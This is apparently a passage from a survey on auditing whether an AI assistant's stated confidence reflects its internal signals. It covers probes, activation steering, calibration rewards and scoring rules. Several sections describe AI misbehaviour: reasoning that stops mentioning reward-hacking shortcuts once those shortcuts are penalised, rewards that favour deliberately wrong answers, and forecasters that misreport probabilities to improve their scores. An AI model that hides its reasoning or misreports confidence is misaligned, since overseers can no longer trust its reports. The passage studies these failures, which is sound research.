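The stated numbers can be informative even when the directions are perpendicular. Height and weight are perpendicular axes on a chart, yet taller people tend to weigh more. Similarly, the model's accuracy and stated confidence could rise and fall together, although the result suggests that no single internal quantity determines both.

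How closely a model's stated confidence matches its internal confidence seems to depend on the model and the task. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that for models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence did little better than guessing. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that on a hard ten-option test, their five main models stated confidence 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities on average. On easier tests, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probability, or better. Kim and Kang found an average AUC of 0.702 for stated confidence, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

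Internal measures can also stay high when accuracy collapses. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter model on identifying food in 100 photographs, before and after degrading the images. Under strong glare, token probability separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did (0.91 against 0.69), although this comparison rests on only 13 errors. In near-darkness, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but token probability fell by only about 6 points and stated confidence by 3.

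Miao and Ungar leave open whether their result holds for larger models, so an auditor of a frontier system would have to repeat the test on it.

### What text alone can't establish

Customers of a closed model may have only its text. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that nobody can use text alone to reliably distinguish answers grounded in knowledge from plausible inventions. Their first proof uses a question about a study by a Dr. Yamamoto:

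1. In one possible world the study exists, and the honest reply is to give its conclusion. In another, neither the study nor Dr. Yamamoto exists, and the honest reply is to decline.
2. The model sees only the question, so it gives each reply with the same probability in both worlds.
3. If ε is the tolerated failure rate, honesty requires a probability of at least 1 − ε for giving the conclusion and at least 1 − ε for declining.
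4. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but they would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below one half.

The second proof covers models that can look things up and assumes the supervisor can do only a limited amount of checking. If checking an invented answer would exceed that limit in both worlds, the supervisor sees the same text and gives the same reward in each, so it can't train the model to behave differently in the two worlds. Adding more judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous judge passed on.

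The conclusions depend on strong assumptions. The first proof holds the model fixed while the world changes, but a real model learns from text written in its own world, so its weights might have been different if Dr. Yamamoto had published. The proof also allows only an answer or a refusal, not a reply such as "I'm 40% sure that this study exists." If its assumptions held, token probabilities wouldn't help either, because a fixed model computes the same probabilities when given the same question. The second proof doesn't account for what a model might learn from answers that the supervisor can check. Mason and Anand describe the link between their definitions and real models as an informal argument, not a proof.

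In the supplier case, an assistant with an internal confidence of 87% and one with an internal confidence of 60% could write exactly the same forecast, so an auditor couldn't tell them apart by reading it. An auditor who can rerun the model has more evidence, because the frequency of each answer over many runs approximates its probability.

Mason and Anand also tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the models had usually stated higher confidence in the wrong one (AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, where 0.5 is chance). The questions included some about made-up syndromes and conference talks, chosen to provoke the models into inventing answers. This may explain why Kim and Kang found the opposite on ordinary questions.

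The proposed remedy is to export token entropy along with the text. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and rises as more tokens become plausible. On 200 questions, half with known answers and half without, entropy separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.757 across four models. No single feature of the text, such as length, exceeded 0.70. In tests on five more models, some much larger, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88. Exporting entropy added about 2.4% to the cost of running the model.

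The 0.757 figure measures how well the method separates answerable from unanswerable questions, not how well it detects wrong answers or inflated probabilities. The method also fails on citations, because models had lower entropy when inventing references than when producing real ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether invented content generally has higher or lower entropy, so an auditor would first need to test which is true on similar cases.

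### Whether a model has one internal confidence

These disagreements support a more basic objection, that no single quantity counts as the model's belief. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal independent of the measurement method. Kim and Kang's results show that even one method can give very different figures for the same answer. If nothing determines which figure the 87% should have matched, it is unclear what it means to say that the assistant misreported its belief.

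One reply is that the methods measure different things. Token probability measures how likely the next word is, agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a probe estimates how often the model is right when its activations look a certain way. All three could be accurate and still differ. But much of the objection remains, because this reply doesn't identify any of them as the model's belief. Choosing between them would be easier if the developer had trained the model to report a particular internal measure, since the auditor could then check the stated number against that one.

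The auditor can still make a narrower claim that someone else can check, such as "the assistant stated 87% when its token probability for a delay was 60%." Saying that the assistant believed 60% would go beyond the evidence. As with reference classes, the auditor should choose the method, the prompt and any conversion of scales before seeing the results.

Comparing the disputed forecast with others avoids some of the problems of scale. Suppose the company has saved 200 other forecasts at 87%, and the token probability of "late" was between 80% and 95% in 190 of them. A token probability of 60% in the supplier forecast would then be unusual for this assistant, whether or not it represents a belief. The auditor could also look up how often deliveries were late when the token probability was near 60%, though the result would depend on which cases the auditor treated as comparable.

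If all the methods gave figures near 60% after this conversion, the auditor would have good evidence that the stated 87% didn't match the model's internal signals. If they all gave figures near 87%, the fault would more likely be in how the assistant weighed the reports. If the methods disagreed, as in the invented results above, the auditor should leave open whether the stated number was faithful. Even close agreement would be only a correlation, and the auditor would have to intervene in the model to find out whether any of these signals produced the 87%.

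## Finding out what produced the number

An internal signal can match the stated number without having produced it, because both may depend on something else. If the supplier reports sound certain, the model may give "late" a high token probability and also write a high number. The two would then rise and fall together across forecasts, even if the model never used the token probability to choose the number.

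To find the cause, the auditor has to change something and see whether the number changes too. The auditor can do this from outside the model by editing the reports. Researchers can also change the model's activations, which shows more about how it gets from the reports to the number. Before anyone changes the activations, the auditor can check whether the assistant wrote down its reasons.

### What written reasoning can support

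Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the assistant's saved reasoning contains "three separate sources agree, so a delay is very likely", the auditor has a specific explanation to test. The reasoning can also contain admissions that appear nowhere else. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used a second model to look for cheating on coding tasks and found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

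The reasoning can also influence the number, because each word the model generates depends on the text before it. To test this, the auditor can edit the saved reasoning to mention the shared byline and let the model continue from there. A drop from 87% to 65% would show that the reasoning can change the number, though it wouldn't prove that the original reasoning did.

Drawing conclusions from what the reasoning leaves out is much riskier. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer. The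 share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. If a vendor penalised expressions of doubt, its assistant might similarly stop writing "these two reports look alike", whether or not the likeness affects its forecast.

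Other research has found that models' explanations often leave out things that influenced their answers, and that some models can control what their reasoning shows. An auditor should therefore test a written reason by changing the thing it mentions, and rely on the reason only if the number also changes.

### Tracing confidence through the model

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the source of stated confidence inside Gemma 3 27B, one of the company's own models. The model answered trivia questions and then chose a confidence category such as "almost certain". It wrote no reasoning, which made the process easier to trace.

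The team compared two explanations. The model might work out its confidence only when prompted for it, by looking back at the question and answer. Or it might assess each answer automatically, store the result and retrieve it later.

These explanations make different predictions because a language model processes text from left to right. In the experiment, a line break followed the answer, and a colon came just before the confidence rating. At the line break, the model had not yet reached the request for a rating. If changing the activations there changes the rating, the model must already have stored information relevant to its confidence.

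The researchers intervened in four ways:

1. They steered the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations to see how the output changes. The direction was the difference between the average activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases. Adding it at the line break raised the stated confidence, and adding its opposite lowered it.
2. They corrupted the answer by replacing the model's representation of it with an average from 100 other cases. Stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the lost confidence.
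3. They left the answer intact but replaced the activations at the line break with an average of 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases. This partly disrupted the ratings.
4. They swapped activations between cases. When a high-confidence case received the line-break activations of a low-confidence case, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it.

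Swapping in activations from another case at the line break moved the rating towards that case's confidence, and by more than the disruption from swaps between cases with similar confidence. This addresses the objection to the other results that these activations might simply represent the answer, such as "Paris". If they did, replacing them would disrupt the rating in the same way whichever case the new activations came from.

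The same interventions had no effect one token after the line break. They did have an effect at the colon, but only from about layer 30 of the model, whereas the effects at the line break peaked earlier, around layers 21 to 26. This order is consistent with the model storing an assessment first and retrieving it later.

#### Blocking the flow of information

The team also blocked the routes the model uses to carry information between positions in the text. For this test, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 9.

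| Blocked route | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the colon | About 10%, the same as a control |
| From the line break to the colon | Up to 21% |
| From the answer to the line break | About 20% |

Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer made no more difference than the control. It should have caused the most disruption if the model worked out its confidence only at the colon.

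However, even the most disruptive block left about four in five ratings unchanged. With a longer prompt, blocking the route from the line break to the colon had no effect, perhaps because the information passed through the words in between. Kumaran and colleagues think storage and retrieval is the main route to a stated confidence in these tests, but not necessarily the only one.

#### More than token probability

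The stored assessment contains more than the token probabilities of the answer. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering the model just before the answer, where it chooses the first word, had no effect on the rating.

If the assistant works in the same way, its stated confidence may come from an assessment separate from the token probability, so a stated 87% alongside a token probability of 71% isn't by itself evidence of misreporting. The separate assessment isn't necessarily more accurate than the token probability. In this experiment, token probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did (AUC of 0.75 against 0.71).

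Probes could also read confidence from places where steering had no effect, which supports the earlier warning that a probe may find information the model doesn't use.

The main pattern held for two other question sets, for ratings from 0 to 100 and for the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B. It mostly held for Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning. Restoring and swapping activations at the line break worked in Magistral, but averaging them out had no clear effect, because the model could also get the same information through its reasoning text. Someone who tried only averaging could have wrongly concluded that the line break didn't matter.

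### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence can depend on an internal assessment of something other than whether its answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two phases. In the first, a model answered a question and separately stated its confidence. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, knowing a fictitious user would see it, or to abstain and say "I don't know". Nothing in the first phase mentioned this choice.

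Kumaran then measured how well the stated confidence predicted each outcome:

gap = AUC for the decision to commit or abstain − AUC for correctness

Stated confidence was a better guide to whether the model would stand by an answer than to whether the answer was right, with an average gap of +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. For token probability, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero. Four of the eight models write out their reasoning, and their gaps were about as large as the others'.

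#### The threshold explanation

Stated confidence could predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness, even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and another 100 at 60%. It commits to all the answers at 80% and abstains on the rest. Its confidence then predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUC of 1. But 20 of the answers at 80% are wrong and 60 of the answers at 60% are right, so the AUC for correctness is only 0.62, a gap of 0.38.

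To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict and examined the remainder. Token probability was the best available guide to correctness in models that don't write out their reasoning. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise that predicts neither outcome. The table gives the median results of this test and the reverse test for eight combinations of model and question set.

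| What remains | AUC for the later decision | AUC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part that token probability predicts | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, without the part that stated confidence predicts | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remainder of stated confidence still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains some information about correctness but also a component tied to commitment.

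The test has a weakness, because a flawed estimate of correctness could also produce the result Kumaran found. If the model overrates a wrong answer, and this error affects both the number it states and its later decision, the leftover confidence would predict the decision but not correctness. The exception is if the errors arose only as the model wrote the number. But a flawed estimate less easily explains why, in several combinations, answers with less leftover confidence were more often right.

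The test is also less informative for models that write out their reasoning, because token probability is a poorer guide to whether their answers are correct. Stated confidence was a better guide in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two.

#### Evidence from activations

Kumaran also trained probes on the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered, before it saw the choice to commit or abstain. These probes predicted the later decision with an AUC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUC of only 0.66. Probes on activations from just before the answer reached 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. So a strong signal of the decision was present as soon as the model had answered.

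To test whether this signal affects the decision, Kumaran took the direction associated with stated confidence and removed everything it shared with the direction for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model seldom abstained anyway. Kumaran infers that the stated number and the decision share an internal cause, not that the number causes the decision.

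### Steering the decision to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that such internal states affect behaviour. Gemma 3 27B could answer or abstain on each of 500 multiple-choice questions. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of them. Strong steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and strong steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. As abstention fell, the accuracy of the answers it gave fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the steering had made the model more willing to answer without improving its knowledge.

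The researchers used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible routes, to estimate how the steering worked. About 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and another 26% came from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This division is less informative than it looks because the "confidence" in abstaining is the token probability of choosing that option, which is very close to the behaviour the analysis is meant to explain.

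In all four models tested, stated confidence and token probability each helped predict abstention after the researchers controlled for the other. The researchers describe both measures as "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. In Gemma, activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in token probability.

The swap experiments, by contrast, found only a weak signal of stated confidence before the answer. The format may explain the difference. In a multiple-choice test, the model reads every possible answer before giving its own, so it can assess them earlier. An auditor can't assume that the relevant state is in the same place for every kind of task.

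### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, using puzzles with a clear right answer (*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, 2026). In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not in the white one. If asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say that it might be. Saying that it is would be overconfident.

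The model could express uncertainty by using a word such as "might", saying "I don't know", or giving a score below 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers identified the 20 features, or recurring patterns in the activations, that pushed it most strongly towards words like "might". They then tripled the strength of these features in cases where the model had been overconfident.

| Way of expressing uncertainty | Overconfident answers to uncertain puzzles | Errors that the stronger features corrected |
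|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

Suppressing the 20 features removed almost all of the model's hedges, while suppressing the 20 main features for certainty made no difference. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model sounds certain by default unless a small group of features overrides this. The override barely affected the numerical scores. In the overconfident cases, the model already assigned an average probability of 95% to a score of 5.

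The study covers only one small model, which answered without written reasoning. If the supplier's customer saved both the assistant's prose and its number, the auditor should still compare them. An assistant may write that the supplier "might" be late yet state 87% in the same forecast, and the prose could be the better guide.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also found a small set of components in each model it studied that pushes stated confidence up. Within each model, these components worked in much the same way on different question sets. They responded to the model's chosen answer, largely regardless of whether it was right. The paper leaves open how the rest of the system estimates confidence.

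### Three interpretations

Researchers disagree about what a model's stated confidence reflects. It could be the model's evaluation of its own answer, a distorted version of a better internal signal, or a sign of how ready the model is to commit to an answer. An auditor of the supplier forecast would look for something different in each case.

| Interpretation | What the 87% would reflect | What the auditor should examine |
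|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The assistant's own assessment of its forecast | How that assessment treated the copied reports |
| Faulty readout | A better assessment, distorted before it reached the user | Whether an internal signal predicts delays better than the stated number does |
| Readiness to commit | How firmly the assistant would stand by the forecast | Whether the number moves with the stakes when the evidence stays the same |

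The swap experiments support self-evaluation, because they point to an assessment that the model makes before anyone asks for one. *The Value Axis* (2026) also supports it, with experiments that steered the model Qwen3 along a direction that reflects whether the model is on the right track. Qwen3 was shown 400 unfinished solutions to competition mathematics problems and asked whether the answer would probably be right. Positive steering produced more "yes" answers. When the question was inverted, the same steering produced fewer, so it wasn't just making the model say "yes".

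On this interpretation, the assistant may have accurately reported a mistaken assessment. Adjusting its output wouldn't make it recognise the copies, so the vendor would have to fix how it weighs evidence.

The evidence for a faulty readout comes from the mechanisms that inflate stated confidence, and from Miao and Ungar's finding that a model can represent accuracy and stated confidence in separate directions. If a distorted readout produced the 87%, the number may reflect the assistant's habits more than this delivery. The auditor would still have to show on other deliveries that the internal signal is more accurate than the stated confidence, because an internal figure closer to 65% could be right by chance.

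Kumaran's two-phase study supports readiness to commit as the source of stated confidence, but *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) offers some evidence against it. Steering along a "commit" direction, which makes a model less likely to go back on an answer as it reasons, moved stated confidence by less than one point on average, on a scale from 0 to 9. Negative steering along a separate confidence direction moved it by more than two points at almost every starting level. This evidence is indirect, because carrying on with a line of reasoning differs from standing by a finished answer.

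More than one interpretation could be right at once. A model might evaluate its answer, become ready to commit to it as a result, and then inflate the number when writing it. Kumaran also describes readiness as a kind of self-evaluation, but one that matches the model's later behaviour more closely than it matches the answer's correctness. The main dispute is over the part of stated confidence that predicts commitment but not correctness, which could be error in an estimate of correctness or a separate influence on the number.

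An auditor can look for such an influence by changing the stakes, for example by rerunning the forecast with a standby that costs ten times as much. The higher price may give the assistant good reason not to book the standby, but it should not change the stated probability of a late delivery. If that probability falls from 87% to 70%, something other than the evidence is affecting it.

Past bookings are harder to interpret because the threshold explanation could apply again. The number might predict bookings better than delays just because the company told the assistant to book a standby whenever its forecast exceeded 80%.

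### Using these experiments on one forecast

Experiments over hundreds of cases measure average effects, so they can't establish which interpretation fits the supplier forecast. A mechanism that usually matters may have played no part in this one. The gap of +0.16 measures how confidence ranks many answers, so it doesn't show that readiness to commit raised any particular number.

If the auditor has the model's weights and can replay the original run exactly, the auditor can intervene on the disputed forecast itself. One way is a swap:

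1. Replay the forecast and confirm that it gives 87%.
2. Run a version of the record in which the copies are merged into one report, and save the activations just after the assistant writes "late". Suppose this version gives 65%.
3. Put those activations into the original run at the same point and let the assistant state its confidence again.
4. Repeat the swap with activations from ten other forecasts at 87%, as a control.

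Suppose the activations from the merged version lower the number to 72%, while those from the ten controls leave it between 85% and 89%. Replacing what the assistant had stored after "late" would then have removed 15 points of the 22-point gap between 87% and 65%. This would be evidence that much of the excess was present before the assistant wrote its number, which would make a fault confined to the final step less likely. It wouldn't show whether the stored state was an evaluation of the forecast or a readiness to act on it.

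A swap that changed nothing wouldn't show that the stored state was irrelevant. The assistant might have reached the same number through its written reasoning or in some other way, as Magistral could when the researchers averaged out the activations at the line break.

The auditor would also have to use other saved forecasts to find the right place to intervene before intervening on the disputed one. The published experiments on activations mostly concern short answers to factual and mathematical questions, where confidence means the chance that the answer is right. In the supplier case, the number is the probability of a future event, and an assistant that thinks a delay is 65% likely can be quite sure that 65% is right.

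Customers of a closed model can't do the swap themselves, but they can still change the cost of the standby and rerun the forecast.

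## Checking whether the system had reason to report honestly

If the assistant's probability of a delay changes with the price of the standby, the auditor should look for whatever taught it to let the stakes affect the number. The auditor can check which outputs the developer rewarded more in training and whether the vendor now earns more from some forecasts than from others.

A training reward changes the model directly by making rewarded outputs more likely. A sales commission goes to the vendor, so it can change a forecast only through something the vendor does, such as tuning the model on revenue data, adding instructions that encourage bookings, or raising the number before the company sees it. The auditor should therefore ask for the reward formula, the training code and data, the hidden instructions, and any contract that pays the vendor for bookings.

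### Rewards for correct answers

Developers usually train reasoning models by having them attempt many questions and making the outputs that score well more likely. The standard score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a 65% chance of being right earns 0.65 points on average whether the model adds "50% sure" or "100% sure", so this reward doesn't favor any particular stated confidence.

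Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward. If p is the chance that the answer is right and q the stated confidence, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when the model states p, so honesty pays best:

| Stated confidence when p is 65% | Expected reward, correctness only | Expected reward, correctness minus Brier score |
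|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 87% | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The p² term gives the model an incentive to answer correctly. If the Brier score were the only reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that strategy scores 0, while giving an answer with a 65% chance of being right and stating 65% confidence scores 0.42 on average.

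Damani and colleagues tested both rewards on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions. Each came with background paragraphs, from which they had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | AUC, similar questions | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
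|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that was right 63% of the time and always claimed to be 100% sure would have a calibration error of 0.37 and a chance-level AUC of 0.50, the same as the correctness-only model. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the Brier term reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

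Even with the better reward, the error on unfamiliar questions was still 0.21. An auditor of the supplier forecast should therefore ask whether the system was trained on delivery forecasts or anything similar.

### Rewards that go wrong

Putting too much weight on the Brier term can reward a model for answering wrong on purpose. Suppose the model's best answer to a hard question has a 30% chance of being right. At the original weight, an honest attempt scores 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0% scores 0. If a developer doubles the weight, the honest attempt averages 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, which is worse than the 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

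Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that adding a Brier term to the correctness reward is sure not to favour deliberately wrong answers only if the term's weight is at most 1. Adding a logarithmic score is never safe at any weight, because its penalties have no upper limit. They also found that models gave deliberately wrong answers to some questions in practical datasets when doing so increased their reward.

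Some safe rewards penalise overconfidence more than others do. The table shows the expected loss from stating a confidence 20 points above or below the correct 65%, under three of the rewards that Tan and colleagues analysed.

| Reward | Loss from stating 85% | Loss from stating 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.097 | 0.042 |

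Reporting 65% earns the highest expected reward under all three. But training never works perfectly, and Tan and colleagues found that the remaining errors tend to be in the direction the reward penalizes less. If the vendor used a reward like the second, the auditor should be less surprised by an inflated number.

Training software can also distort a good reward. A popular training method called GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that the subtraction is harmless, but that the division can change which probability earns the most. For large groups, and ignoring a small constant, training pushes the model towards

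q̃(k) = [q(k)/σ(k)] / Σ [q(j)/σ(j)]

where q(k) is the supported probability of outcome k and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the group's scores if k happens.

Suppose the evidence supports a 65% probability of a delay, and half the model's forecasts say 80% and half say 90%. If the delivery is late, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.015. If it is on time, they are 0.64 and 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.085. Dividing the probability of each outcome by its standard deviation gives a weight of 43.3 for late and 4.1 for on time, so training pushes the model towards 43.3/47.4, or 91%. This would make an overconfident model more overconfident, although the expected Brier score is lowest at 65%.

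With other spreads, or more than two outcomes, the distortion can instead flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the division step made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's favored outcome happened, so a vendor that checked only accuracy would probably have missed the problem. The auditor needs the training code as well as the name of the scoring rule.

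### What the training examples taught

Some developers train a model to state its confidence by using examples instead of rewards. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B learned from its own answers, each labelled with a confidence based on how many of ten attempts were correct. The first training set left out questions that the model usually got wrong, so almost every label was high, and the model went on stating high confidence whether or not it was right.

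Adding the difficult questions helped, but the model then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%. An auditor who knew this would read "95%" only as "probably right".

Training examples can also aim at faithfulness instead of accuracy. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and measured how many contradicted the answer they were going to hedge. They added a matching hedge, such as "very likely" for 80% to 90% agreement, and trained the model on the hedged answers. On a scale where 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to the agreement and 1 is a perfect match, OLMo 2 13B improved from 0.52 to 0.78. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the question set.

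For a model trained this way, the auditor should compare the stated confidence with the agreement among repeated answers. But this training doesn't check the answers against the facts, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times would learn to report that it is certain.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

Proper scoring rules favor honesty only under certain conditions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points to McCarthy's 1956 condition that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event.

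Suppose the assistant's forecast is public. A high forecast probability of delay makes the supplier's other customers cancel their orders, which leaves the supplier short of cash and more likely to deliver late. If the assistant forecasts a delay with probability q, the actual chance of a delay is 0.3 + 0.5q.

| Forecast | Chance of a delay after the forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
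| 0% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Only the 60% forecast is accurate once customers have reacted to it. But the 100% forecast has the best (lowest) Brier score, because it makes the outcome more predictable.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after it has influenced events. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can fail in this way, even when there is only one fixed point and the world dampens the forecast's influence, as in the example. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

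One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. Readers react to the forecast, and the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Reports of 10% and 90% are both honest and have the same expected Brier score, 0.09 (lower is better), although the second makes a run much more likely. The AI can do better than either by dishonestly forecasting a run with certainty, which makes the chance of one 94.6% and the expected score 0.054.

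For yes-or-no events, a designer who can limit the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring report as close to honest as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs rules that remove the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events.

A forecast can't change the past, so the simplest protection is to train on events that are already over, as Ye and colleagues did with their forecasting agent. The risk is greater if a vendor keeps training the assistant on the results of live forecasts. In the supplier case, the auditor should ask whether the supplier could have learned of the forecast or the standby booking, and whether the result went back into training.

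### When the decision hides an outcome

A company that asks an AI assistant about two suppliers and orders from one will never learn how the other would have performed. Suppose the assistant's internal confidence in an on-time delivery is 60% for supplier A and 10% for supplier B. The company orders from the supplier with the higher stated confidence and scores only the forecast for that supplier.

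If the assistant is honest, the company chooses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the assistant says 5% for A and 10% for B, the company chooses B, and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The assistant gets a better score by steering the company to a supplier that will almost certainly be late, and nobody tests its false claim about A.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) study this problem for a decision-maker who always takes the action with the highest stated chance of success. They prove that no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats success and failure alike, such as the Brier score) gives good incentives in that case, and they construct an asymmetric rule that does better.

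The company can fully restore the system's incentive to report honestly if it is willing to choose actions at random. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that this works as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) gives the score to use with this method, an ordinary proper score divided by the probability of choosing the action that was taken.

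Suppose the company orders from the favored supplier 95% of the time and from the other 5% of the time. The expected total is then

0.95 × (score for the favorite/0.95) + 0.05 × (score for the other/0.05)

which is just the sum of the two scores. The assistant can no longer gain by changing which supplier the company prefers. Honest reports have an expected total of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while the false report about A raises it to 0.63.

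The remedy sends one order in 20 to the supplier that looks worse. It also counts each of those orders 20 times, which makes the scores erratic. The company didn't need this remedy in the disputed case, because booking the standby didn't hide the outcome.

### When the forecaster gains from the decision

The disputed forecast is more exposed to a third problem, which is that the forecaster may have a stake in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. Her weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

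Suppose the company books a standby whenever the vendor forecasts at least an 80% chance of a delay. The company pays the vendor a fee minus $10 times the Brier score, and the standby supplier pays the vendor a $5 commission on each booking. The vendor's honest forecast is 65%. Raising it to 80% costs the vendor $10 × 0.15², or about 23 cents on average, and earns it $5.

Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, which sets the payment so that it and the forecaster's private gain add up to a proper score. Here the company could pay the vendor an extra $5 whenever the company doesn't book a standby. The vendor would then get $5 either way, and only the Brier score would depend on its forecast.

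This works exactly only if the company knows the commission. If the commission is really $6, the vendor still gains $1 from a booking, enough to offset the penalty for a misreport of up to 32 points, since 10 × 0.32² is about $1. Charging more for inaccuracy reduces the problem. At $1,000 per unit of Brier score, the same $1 would offset the penalty for a misreport of only about 3 points. Boutilier proves general limits of this kind for cases where the forecaster's interests are only partly known.

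### The Confidence Game

Many AI services have no scoring rule. Their vendors earn money when customers use them, and only the fear of losing customers discourages exaggeration. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this situation over two rounds.

In each round, a user has a task and can do it herself or delegate it to an AI agent. The agent knows whether its chance of success is 85% or 15% and tells the user one of these numbers, truthfully or not. In the experiments, the payoffs were:

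| | User's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| User delegates and the agent succeeds | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| User delegates and the agent fails | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| User does the task herself | 0.50 | 0 |

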